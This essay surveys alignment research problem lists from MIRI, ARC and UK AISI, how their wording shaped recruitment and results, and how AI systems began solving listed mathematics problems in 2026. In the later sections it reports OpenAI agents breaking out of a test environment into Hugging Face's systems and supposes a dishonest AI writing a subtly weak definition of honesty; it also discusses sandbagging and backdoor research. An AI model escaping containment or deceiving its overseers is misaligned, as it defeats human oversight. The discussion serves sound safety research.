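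Days after the London meeting, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute began a programme organised by Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson, which ran from 3 November to 12 December. Many mathematicians want to contribute to AI safety but "lack a clear entry point", according to the institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*. One of the programme's main aims was to work out guiding questions in consultation with experts. The UK list was already public, which suggests that the organisers did not think a list alone was enough of an entry point.

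The programme used the existing lists as teaching material. Edmund Lau of UK AISI, who had helped lead its call for research on learning theory, answered questions in the second week. Cole Wyeth lectured on MIRI's reflective oracles. Vanessa Kosoy gave seven talks, including one on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about choosing when someone has already predicted your choice. The paradox is closely related to MIRI's problem of logical counterfactuals.

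The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute lists the programme's speakers, many of whom already worked on AI or its safety. The programme's success depends on the people who came to learn, and a list of speakers doesn't identify them. A mathematician who attended for six weeks would certainly have understood more than one who spent an afternoon reading a web page, but a fair test would be whether any of those who attended were writing about these questions in 2027.

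Murfet himself gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, and then co-founded Resolution. None of the three lists appears to have prompted his move. He already had his own research programme, which used algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, to investigate how neural networks learn.

### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

The newest route into the field is the residency. In September 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, and Andrew Critch founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. It will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who build advanced AI models. Its first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety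 institute*). The first semester starts in January 2027, and the institute is still looking for more funders (Jackson, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*).

Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July for work that helped prove the André–Oort conjecture in number theory and geometry. According to Jackson, he announced at a press conference after the award that he would join OpenAI's safety team, but founded the institute instead. The next day he said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that he was using the publicity to "direct people into AI safety as much as I can".

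Tsimerman did not need a list to interest him in the subject. In 2025 he had co-written a paper about possible futures in which AI kills most or all people, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. A mathematician who hesitates to spend a semester on an unfamiliar topic may be reassured that a Fields medallist has done the same, and ARC's prize money could not provide that reassurance.

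Visitors who come for a semester also give up much less than Murfet did. Faculty can usually arrange leave and return to their posts, so they lose only a few months if the visit is unsuccessful. If they continue at home, they can teach the subject to their own students, who would then enter the field without leaving another. But it is also easy to stop working on the subject after going home. The institute could learn a lot by recording what its first 30 visitors worked on before they came and what they are working on in 2029.

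If the first $10 million paid for only one semester with 30 visitors, the cost would be about $333,000 per person. The money presumably has to last longer, since Jackson describes an institute that is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields.

The problem is still hard to explain in person, but a speaker can notice confusion that he would miss on paper. Mike Winer, who left a promising career in physics to join ARC in 2024, recently filled a whiteboard with equations for some visiting mathematicians from Berkeley and asked whether it made sense. They looked at him in silence, so he started again by explaining what ARC was trying to achieve, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*.

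### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Economists have studied similar attempts to steer scientists. In a 2020 paper, Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to apply for grants on topics further from their own. He studied cases where the US National Institutes of Health invited applications on a topic it had chosen, and compared the money on offer with how far the topic was from scientists' earlier work. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he described as a small change, cost about $1 million.

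The average Alignment Project grant was about £450,000, or roughly $600,000. If Myers's figure applied to theorists, most grants would be too small to draw anyone far from their current topic, and the fund would mainly attract people already close to its topics. Theorists may need less money to switch, because a complexity theorist needs mainly time, whereas a biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, staff and cell lines. However, a theorist also gives up years of accumulated knowledge and a reputation among colleagues, which money does not quickly replace.

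How far theorists must move from their current work matters, as well as how much it costs to move them. A complexity theorist who tries to shrink the estimator in a debate protocol is still doing complexity theory, so UK AISI was asking for a fairly small change. MIRI asked people to think about agents that reason about their own successors, a topic with no established department to recruit from. Myers also found that the targeted calls drew more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the extra cost. He studied which grants scientists pursue, so his results don't show whether they stay with a topic after the grant ends.

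A 2010 study by Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani gives more support to open contests. They examined 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories and then opened to outsiders for a prize. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and solvers were more likely to win the further their own field was from the problem's.

One explanation is that a method routine in one field can be new in another. In alignment, for example, the simpler debate protocol uses fractional block sensitivity, but one case is not enough to conclude that outsiders generally do better.

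The companies also had an advantage that ARC lacked in 2022. They could usually test a proposed solution in the laboratory, so a stranger's answer was as easy to judge as an expert's. ARC had to judge each proposal by argument, and an entrant who did not understand its standards was likely to submit something it had already ruled out. The companies did not need the winners to stay, either. A chemist who solved one problem and never entered another contest had given the company everything it paid for, whereas the alignment organisations wanted people who would still be there when the first answer proved inadequate.

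## How does the wording of a problem decide what gets solved?

A mathematician who finds a problem on a published list has little to go on besides its wording, so the wording affects which part of the question they work on and what kind of answer they send back. Authors have to choose how formally to state a problem, what to accept as an answer, how much background a solver needs, and whether to say what a solution would be used for. MIRI, ARC and UK AISI made different choices, and ARC's changed over time.

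### How formal to make the statement

In their 2014 agenda, MIRI's researchers could not yet state most of the fourteen technical problems mathematically. One of these, naturalized induction, is the problem of a predictor that is part of the world it predicts. The researchers asked how to state it formally: which possible worlds contain the predictor, which of those count as simple, and how to score its predictions. Only two of the fourteen problems include a yes-or-no question. One of these questions is whether anyone can formalise logical counterfactuals "in a satisfactory way", so solvers have to guess what would satisfy MIRI.

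The two problems that logical induction later solved also lacked a settled standard for what makes a good set of probabilities for mathematical claims. But sentences of formal logic were already mathematical objects, and Jerzy Łoś and Haim Gaifman had studied probabilities for them in 1955 and 1964. A theorist could therefore propose a standard and find out whether anything met it. In 2013, for example, Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a set of probabilities with attractive properties, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program could approximate it.

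Corrigibility, MIRI's name for reasoning that leaves an agent open to correction, had no existing mathematics to start from. Theorists can check a proposed definition only against people's intuitions, and in 2014 MIRI still called a formal version "elusive". Formally stated problems do seem to lead to theorems, but in MIRI's case a loosely worded question was enough if its subject was already mathematical.

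ARC's contest on random networks combines an exact question with a simplified subject. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal but "remarkably hard", so the contest begins with random ones. Random weights come from a bell curve, which has a simple formula, while no short formula describes the weights produced by a long training run.

The contest uses the same setup as ARC's paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which lists open problems. Even for random networks, nobody knows whether these methods can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or when the network is narrow and the required precision keeps rising. For trained networks, researchers would probably need a record of the training to find the relevant structure. Real inputs are also an obstacle because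 the theory so far assumes inputs that follow a known formula, whereas photographs and sentences come as examples.

Starting with the simple case is reasonable, but the theorems cover the part of the problem that was already mathematical. Someone could win every prize in the contest without addressing the features that might make a real model dangerous, such as behaviour it picked up in training.

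### What to accept as an answer

ARC's 2022 and 2023 prizes had very different acceptance tests. In 2022, an ELK proposal could win if ARC needed a new counterexample to break it. In 2023, ARC would accept either a fast algorithm for the matrix questions or evidence that none exists. *Prizes for matrix completion problems* allowed a proof of difficulty under any assumption already in the literature. For instance, showing that the first question was at least as hard as multiplying two full matrices would have counted as a solution.

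An ELK proposal could win a prize without solving the problem. To solve it, a proposal had to survive every new counterexample ARC could think of, and one good counterexample was enough to defeat it. A strategy with a 90% chance of surviving each of twenty independent objections would have only about a 12% chance of surviving them all. This helps explain why the contest produced more objections than methods.

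However, other theorists have used a worst-case standard and found methods. The theorem about prover-estimator debate covers every strategy a dishonest debater might use. Its protocol limits what a debater can do in each round, so a theorist can reason about all of those strategies at once. In ELK, ARC's imaginary critic could describe any plausible world, and nobody can prove a statement about every plausible world without first defining "plausible". ARC's later game about backdoors defined the attacker's moves, and its researchers found both a defence and a limit on defences. The trouble with ELK may have come more from not defining what the critic could do than from demanding a worst-case solution.

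An exact test can also miss what the sponsor wants. In the random-network contest, for example, improved sampling scored better than the mechanistic methods the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had hoped for. To reward understanding, ARC had to return to the kind of human judgement it had used in 2022. It gives a separate algorithm prize to the entry in which new mechanistic ideas improved most on known methods, and judges this by reading entrants' explanations, probably starting with the highest scorers. ARC says it is less interested in finely tuned constants and careful performance optimisation, which can easily raise a score.

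### How much a solver needs to know

Entrants to the ELK contest had to learn ARC's way of thinking before they could write anything useful. ARC saw this as a benefit, since trying to solve the worst case was a good way to "get into ARC's headspace". MIRI also needed people who shared its way of thinking, but it had no contest to teach them. Nate Soares wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its work only with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, and had looked for people whose research taste was extremely close to its own.

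By contrast, UK AISI described most of its problems as "parallelizable and modular", and ARC had called its matrix questions self-contained.

The matrix questions show a disadvantage of this approach: a question can stop serving its purpose without the solver noticing. ARC asked them because it wanted its heuristic estimator to take into account that squares are never negative. For example, if A, B and C each have a variance of 1, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with both A and C, then guessing 0.3 for the correlation between A and C implies that 2A − 3B + 2C has a variance of −2.2. This is impossible because a variance is an average of squares. ARC originally wanted an estimator that would avoid this mistake for every combination.

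By the time the Alignment Research Center (ARC) closed the contest, it expected this to be too difficult. Eric Neyman had proved that no fast estimator could have a similar property together with the others ARC wanted, unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal. ARC now expected to ask for less. The estimator could give 0.3 at first, but would have to revise that estimate if someone asked about 2A − 3B + 2C and supplied a proof that its variance cannot be negative.

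Three weeks later, when Angell published algorithms slower than ARC had asked for, ARC no longer needed the property behind the question. The question was self-contained, but Paul Christiano had warned when he announced the results that his explanation for dropping it would probably mean little to readers without a lot of context on ARC's work.

### Whether to say what a solution is for

In one of its problems, UK AISI asks whether researchers can extend Wu and Hilton's 2025 paper on estimating the probability of rare outputs to the problem of eliciting bad contexts. Better estimates might help developers find the inputs that make a model misbehave. Finding those inputs would help them show that the model was not holding back in training, which the debate sketch depends on. UK AISI said the sketch makes clearer exactly what someone has to solve and what they may assume, though it did not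 claim to have invented the problems.

MIRI described a less direct use for solutions to its problems. They were meant to remove confusion, so that whoever builds advanced AI can see the problem clearly, rather than to explain how to build an aligned system. Logical induction, for example, gives "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" when they talk about mathematics. Confusion is a real obstacle, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a paper has reduced it. Soares conceded that people had to judge this progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations.

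Tying a problem to a safety argument makes it easier to see in advance how a result would be used, but if the argument fails, that use may disappear too. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving wrote that his next organisation would pursue several approaches to alignment because no single one was "all that likely to work". If debate turns out not to work, a smaller estimator will mainly interest complexity theorists. Work on eliciting bad contexts would still be useful, because developers will want to find the inputs that make a model misbehave however they trained it.

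A researcher choosing from the list could consider that the problems closest to the debate theorem have the clearest use if debate works and the least use if it doesn't.

### Is it too early to write such lists?

Some researchers think that most of the difficulty in alignment is finding the right question. If they are right, a list of precise problems may come too early, or may draw people to the problems that are easiest to state. MIRI's 2018 update contains perhaps the best argument for this view, though MIRI had published a list itself and did not present the argument as a reason against lists.

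Soares called the goal "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. A ten-year-old who asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor, worked out clearer concepts that students can now learn. Similarly, Michael Faraday understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could pass it on only through hundreds of pages of notes, until James Clerk Maxwell put it into a few equations.

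Soares thought alignment was still at the stage of working out what the problem is. A program that plays Go reasons only about a Go board, and nobody worries that it will take over the world. The danger seems to begin when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say what that means. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits is reasoning about the real world and a chess program is not, though neither has an accurate model of physics. MIRI concluded that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and did not think anyone could yet do this for alignment.

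MIRI's 2014 agenda gives an example of a precise question that was the wrong one for alignment. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a universal measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by how much reward it collects across many possible environments. Hutter had already described AIXI, an ideal agent for this kind of problem. But because the reward depends on what the agent observes, an agent that scores well is likely to take control of its own observations. For example, a system rewarded when a thermometer shows 21 degrees may do better by warming the thermometer than by heating the house. Improving on AIXI would therefore advance the mathematics without producing an agent that people should want.

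However, the measure's precision also made this flaw easier to find. MIRI called the measure insightful and wanted a similar formalisation for agents that are part of their environment. Examining a wrong definition may lead people to the right one sooner than waiting for the confusion to clear.

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher whom MIRI has supported, combines the two views. In the abstract of her last talk at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute in December 2025, she argued that aligning a superintelligence requires "conceptual breakthroughs" in our understanding of agents, and that these must meet strict standards of mathematical and philosophical rigour. Another of her talks addressed the weakness that MIRI had objected to in the 2007 measure. She said that classical theories describe an agent's goals in terms of its actions and perceptions, whereas alignment needs goals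 that refer to objective reality, and she proposed a mathematical framework for such goals.

Kosoy sees the missing concepts as a reason to do more mathematics. Will Petillo gives a related reason in his introduction to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*. He says anyone can join a debate about whether a machine can have goals, but without precise terms, disagreements become a clash of intuitions.

UK AISI argued in May 2025 that there were already enough well-defined problems for many more theorists to work on at once. Irving argued in his keynote at the institute's conference that October, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, that writing problems down also helps to motivate researchers from mature fields, who find alignment frustrating because its core concepts are fuzzy. He advised people who write problems to use the language of each discipline and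 to say what each formalisation captures and misses.

Irving also accepted much of the opposing argument. He said alignment might look intractable until someone finds the right framing, as cryptography did until people realised that some operations are easy to perform but hard to reverse. He thought a newcomer had a better chance of finding such a framing in alignment than in a mature field, because alignment had received only a few thousand person-years of work from a handful of directions. On this view, a list serves partly to attract people who might replace its questions with better ones.

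A reader of the May agenda suggested that some of its problems call for theorems about particular kinds of debate, while others call for a formal version of a vague notion, such as honesty. These notions are much smaller than the whole alignment problem, so the theorist can take a lot of the background for granted. The reader thought the list lacked problems about notions too large for this. For example, nobody is likely to write down a complete definition of human error and then apply it, so researchers might instead have to study how a system could safely start from a rough version and improve it, or learn the notion from some other process.

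In his reply on the UK AISI post, Irving called the two existing groups reasonable and agreed that some of the ideas should be useful without debate. He did not directly address the missing group. For human error, he relied on his assumption that people are wrong about a small, unknown share of questions.

The share of questions people get wrong has to be measured over some collection, and the problem is vague again until that collection is specified. Suppose the share is 1% and encryption makes up 0.5% of the collection. People could then be wrong about every encryption question, so the protocol would have to report uncertainty about any conclusion that rests on those answers alone. If encryption made up half of the collection, people could be wrong about at most 2% of those questions, and many of the same conclusions would stand. A theorist can prove a theorem without specifying the collection,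 but a developer has to specify one to use the theorem.

By the end of 2026, most of the published progress on the UK list had been on theorems about debate. There appears to be no accepted formal definition of honesty or of unexploitable search. This fits the worry that people work on the parts that are easiest to state. It also fits UK AISI's claim that well-scoped problems let people start quickly. Eighteen months is a short time to expect a good definition of honesty.

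### What else differed between the lists

The lists differ in much more than their wording. Funding ranged from nothing at MIRI to about £27 million at UK AISI. ARC's prize ended nine months before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation, and the UK list came out more than two years after ChatGPT's release. MIRI was a small non-profit that many academics had never heard of, whereas applicants to the UK fund could tell their departments that a government had endorsed the topic. Any of these differences could explain why one list drew more people or better theorems.

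Difficulty also affects wording. Authors can state a problem exactly only when they already understand it fairly well, and well-understood problems are often closer to being solved. An exact statement may therefore be partly a sign that a problem is tractable, but it is not a reliable one. Both matrix questions were exact, and the Alignment Research Center concluded from its contest that they were hard.

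Some comparisons hold part of this constant:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's prizes of 2022 and 2023 | Organisation, leader and long-term aim | Size of the prizes, difficulty, and what ARC had learned in between |
| MIRI's fourteen problems with one another | Authors, date and lack of prize money | Difficulty, and which problems MIRI's own staff preferred |
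| Debate and honesty on the UK list | Funder, date and type of grant | Number of subproblems, and whether a published proof existed |
| The no-coincidence conjecture, from ARC and on the UK list | The conjecture itself | Sponsor, money and audience |
| The AI Alignment Prize and the ELK prize | Prize format and online community | Date, organisers and money |

The most useful comparison is between ARC's problems before and after 2022, because ARC changed how it wrote them while keeping the same leader and the same concern. Its informal problem drew 197 proposals and no theorems. Its later, more exact problems led to algorithms, proofs and eventually a refuted conjecture, but these results were further from the original problem of the diamond in the vault. This is what one would expect if formal wording brings theorems about a narrower part of the problem.

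But ARC changed several things at once. The top prize fell from $50,000 to $5,000 per matrix question. ARC announced the total number of entries in 2022 but only "a number of submissions" in 2023, so it is unclear how much the new wording affected turnout. ARC's own researchers also produced many of the later theorems, and would have been working on the subject anyway. When ARC adopted the goal of matching random sampling, *Competing with sampling* described it as both more concrete than ARC's earlier goals and more directly tied to useful applications, so even within one organisation it is hard to tell whether the exact wording or the clearer purpose made the difference.

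The AI Alignment Prize rewarded good alignment work in general, while the later ELK prize was for work on a single problem. According to figures on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted several such prizes, all rounds of the AI Alignment Prize together drew about half as many entries as the ELK prize. A prize for a specific problem may be easier to enter because entrants don't have to invent a topic first, but the AI Alignment Prize also ran when fewer people worked on alignment.

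The no-coincidence conjecture is unusual because two sponsors, ARC and UK AISI, have put the same question to theorists. UK AISI included it in its May 2025 list and later offered grants for work on it, among many other topics. If a theorist who had ignored the conjecture when ARC published it went on to prove or refute it with a UK grant, that would be some evidence that money or a government's name matters even when the wording does not change.

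UK AISI could test the effect of wording more directly in a future funding round as large as its first. It could show half the visitors to its website a formal version of a problem and the other half an informal version with the same grant attached, then compare who applied, what they proposed and what they had proved two years later. No alignment funder appears to have tried this.

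## What are such lists for once AI systems can solve stated problems?

In 2026 AI systems began solving problems from published lists, some within hours. The best evidence comes from pure mathematics, where companies have run their models on whole catalogues at once. In alignment, an OpenAI model also refuted ARC's conjecture about estimators. Anyone who states a problem precisely can now expect an AI system to attempt it, perhaps before any mathematician has read it.

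### The Erdős catalogue

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's problems in early 2023 for his own use, because he had trouble keeping track of which ones had been solved. Where Erdős had been unclear, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question. He hoped that modern methods would resolve the obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

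Erdős scattered his problems over more than 1,000 papers, and collecting them in one place also made them convenient for AI companies. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta that the labs realised a single public collection could work as a benchmark. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do comparatively well, and they range from minor puzzles to famous conjectures.

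People soon misread the label "open". In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. That December two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted what they took to be the first Erdős problem an AI system had solved alone. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977. Barreto and Price succeeded with a different problem in January.

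Companies then worked through the catalogue systematically:

| 2026 | Who | Problems tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A team led by Google DeepMind | 700 on Bloom's site | Four new solutions, and nine old ones that people had forgotten |
| May | A second DeepMind team | 353 on Bloom's site | Nine solved |
| October | OpenAI | About 4,000 across mathematics | 372 groups of results, some of them partial |

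*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery* (2026) concluded that the problems it examined had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". MIRI chose its 2014 problems partly because few people worked on them, and a problem that is open for that reason may be easy for a machine to solve.

DeepMind's May team reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means per attempt, and each attempt cost $300, the nine successes cost nearly $12,000 each once failures are included. The team tried only problems that somebody had already written in formal logic, so the people who did that translation helped decide what the system worked on, whether or not those were the most interesting problems.

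AI systems have also solved well-known problems. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had known the conjecture since 1946 and generally believed it. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that OpenAI published ten more results in August and estimated that finding them would cost about $2,000 in computing at its prices.

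Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he no longer sees any point. But the catalogue still gives newcomers a way in. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that people he met through it now invite him to work with them. Bloom has to deal with papers of 100 to 200 pages that people post without having read them.

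The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) has turned some of the remaining problems into a formal test. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

### Four thousand problems in one batch

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

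The wording of the prompt may matter. According to thezvi, the prompt included an instruction to resolve the problem even if it was "open". Barreto and Price had found that GPT-5.2 made little headway when told that nobody knew the answer. Someone who pastes a problem from a list into a model may therefore get better results by not mentioning that it is unsolved.

About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI said an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes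 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credited outside experts.

Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Reading them all will take a long time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

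Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would help anyone who maintains a list. If a model fails on a problem but solves related ones, the problem is more likely to be hard than neglected, and is a better use of a person's time. A list of failures would be close to the core of difficult problems that Bloom hoped to find.

Several mathematicians suggested that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI models can already help write such lists, though a question that a model can pose and solve may not be one that anybody needs answered.

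### Checking the statement and understanding the proof

List authors used to need outsiders mainly for the proofs. As machines produce more proofs, the remaining work is choosing the questions, checking that each formal statement captures what people need to know, and understanding the answers.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows that a proof can add little to mathematicians' understanding. The company published it in September as a 166-page paper. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed it was technically correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

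The company also released Lean code for the proof. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the code does not match the written argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two proofs.

This kind of mismatch between a proof and its explanation could do more harm in a safety argument. A developer could rely on a Lean proof without following every line, but somebody would have to know exactly what the theorem assumes and concludes. Anyone who learned the assumptions from an explanation of a different proof might check the wrong ones.

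The formal statement can also be wrong. Suppose a model turns UK AISI's question about human error into a theorem, and proves that a debate protocol works for every judge who answers all questions correctly and is wrong on 1% of them. No such judge can exist, so the theorem is true but useless. Lean would accept the proof, because Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the definitions. This contradiction is easy to see, but one that arises from several long definitions combined might not be.

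### Writing alignment problems for machines

One response to these results is to write more alignment problems in a form that machines can attempt. The complexity page of the UK list has 34 subproblems. At Epoch AI's budget of $300 per attempt, trying each one once would cost about $10,000, roughly a sixtieth of the average Alignment Project grant. Even if nearly all the attempts failed, the funder would learn from any successes which problems had gone unsolved only through neglect, and could direct its grants to the rest.

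ARC's researchers had spent about a person-year on a conjecture before it was refuted, which supports this view. List authors who first test each formal statement on a model might find that a conjecture is false before asking other people to work on it. This would not necessarily have saved ARC the whole year, because the models available at the start were weaker.

AI systems could also test the assumptions behind the theorems. On 26 October OpenAI released a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption computer scientists had long believed about how fast algorithms can be. If the disproof is correct, results that depend on the hypothesis lose their support. Some alignment theorems also depend on unproved assumptions, such as the cryptographic ones behind ARC's results on backdoors. These assumptions are worth listing alongside the open questions even if nobody has doubted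 them.

Only some of the UK subproblems would suit this approach. A model could look for a smaller estimator, or for a proof that none exists, and an expert could tell whether it had succeeded. A model could also propose a definition of honesty, but people would still have to decide whether it was the right one. On this second view, the alignment problems that AI systems leave unsolved are mostly those that nobody can yet state precisely, and solving the others does not help much with them.

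Mathematicians disagree about whether people will keep the work of developing theories and frameworks. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal in July, expects people to come up with new theories while AI fills in technical details. Several others told Understanding AI that AI would not be good at inventing definitions and frameworks. Jacob Tsimerman, another of this year's medallists, was sceptical, noting that people had also said AI would not be good at research mathematics after it learned to solve contest problems.

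If Tsimerman is right, AI systems may one day write definitions of honesty too, but those definitions would come from the kind of system whose honesty is in question. In 2014, MIRI raised the same difficulty about delegating alignment problems to AI systems. Lean avoids this difficulty for proofs because it can check a proof no matter what produced it. No program can check in the same way that a definition of honesty leaves nothing out, so a dishonest system could hide a flaw by writing a subtly weak definition.

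The error in the withdrawn manuscripts looks like an ordinary mistake, though unintentional errors can still cause harm. People also have reason to be careful about the motives of current systems. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026).

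The debate safety case sketch concerns a company in a similar situation, with one AI-written paper to judge. Mathematicians received hundreds in one day and had a proof checker to help with fewer than half of the main results. An alignment organisation that received hundreds of AI-written papers about honesty would have a proof checker for even fewer of the results, and might need something like debate to judge the rest. UK AISI's problems about debate could therefore matter for checking automated research, including research on alignment.

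### Why mathematicians move to safety work

Tsimerman is worried about AI safety and pessimistic about mathematics as a profession. He expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians do now, and mostly wants people to face that prospect. He announced his move towards safety before OpenAI's large release in October, so the release could not have caused it.

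Most of the mathematicians who spoke to Understanding AI at the International Congress in July were not eager to leave mathematics. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future, and used AI to find methods in unfamiliar areas or to fill gaps in proofs. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon said people early in their careers tended to be more anxious because they are less established. Alon thinks some first-rate mathematicians have gone to AI companies for the pay and because "maybe this is where the action now is". Once there, they could work on safety, but they could just as easily work on making models more capable.

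Mathematicians who are pessimistic about their profession may be easier to recruit, since they would give up less by leaving. But if AI systems soon prove theorems better than people do, they will do so in alignment too, and someone who moves there mainly to prove theorems may not have that job for long. The mathematicians most likely to remain useful are those who can find a better definition or notice that a correct theorem answers the wrong question.

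This also changes how organisations can use problems to find such people. In ARC's 2022 contest, a good proposal was evidence that its author understood the subject. Price says he does not know enough mathematics to check the solutions he gets from chatbots, yet he co-wrote a paper with Terence Tao that settles an Erdős problem. To test an applicant's understanding, an organisation could instead provide a machine-written theorem and ask what the theorem fails to cover.
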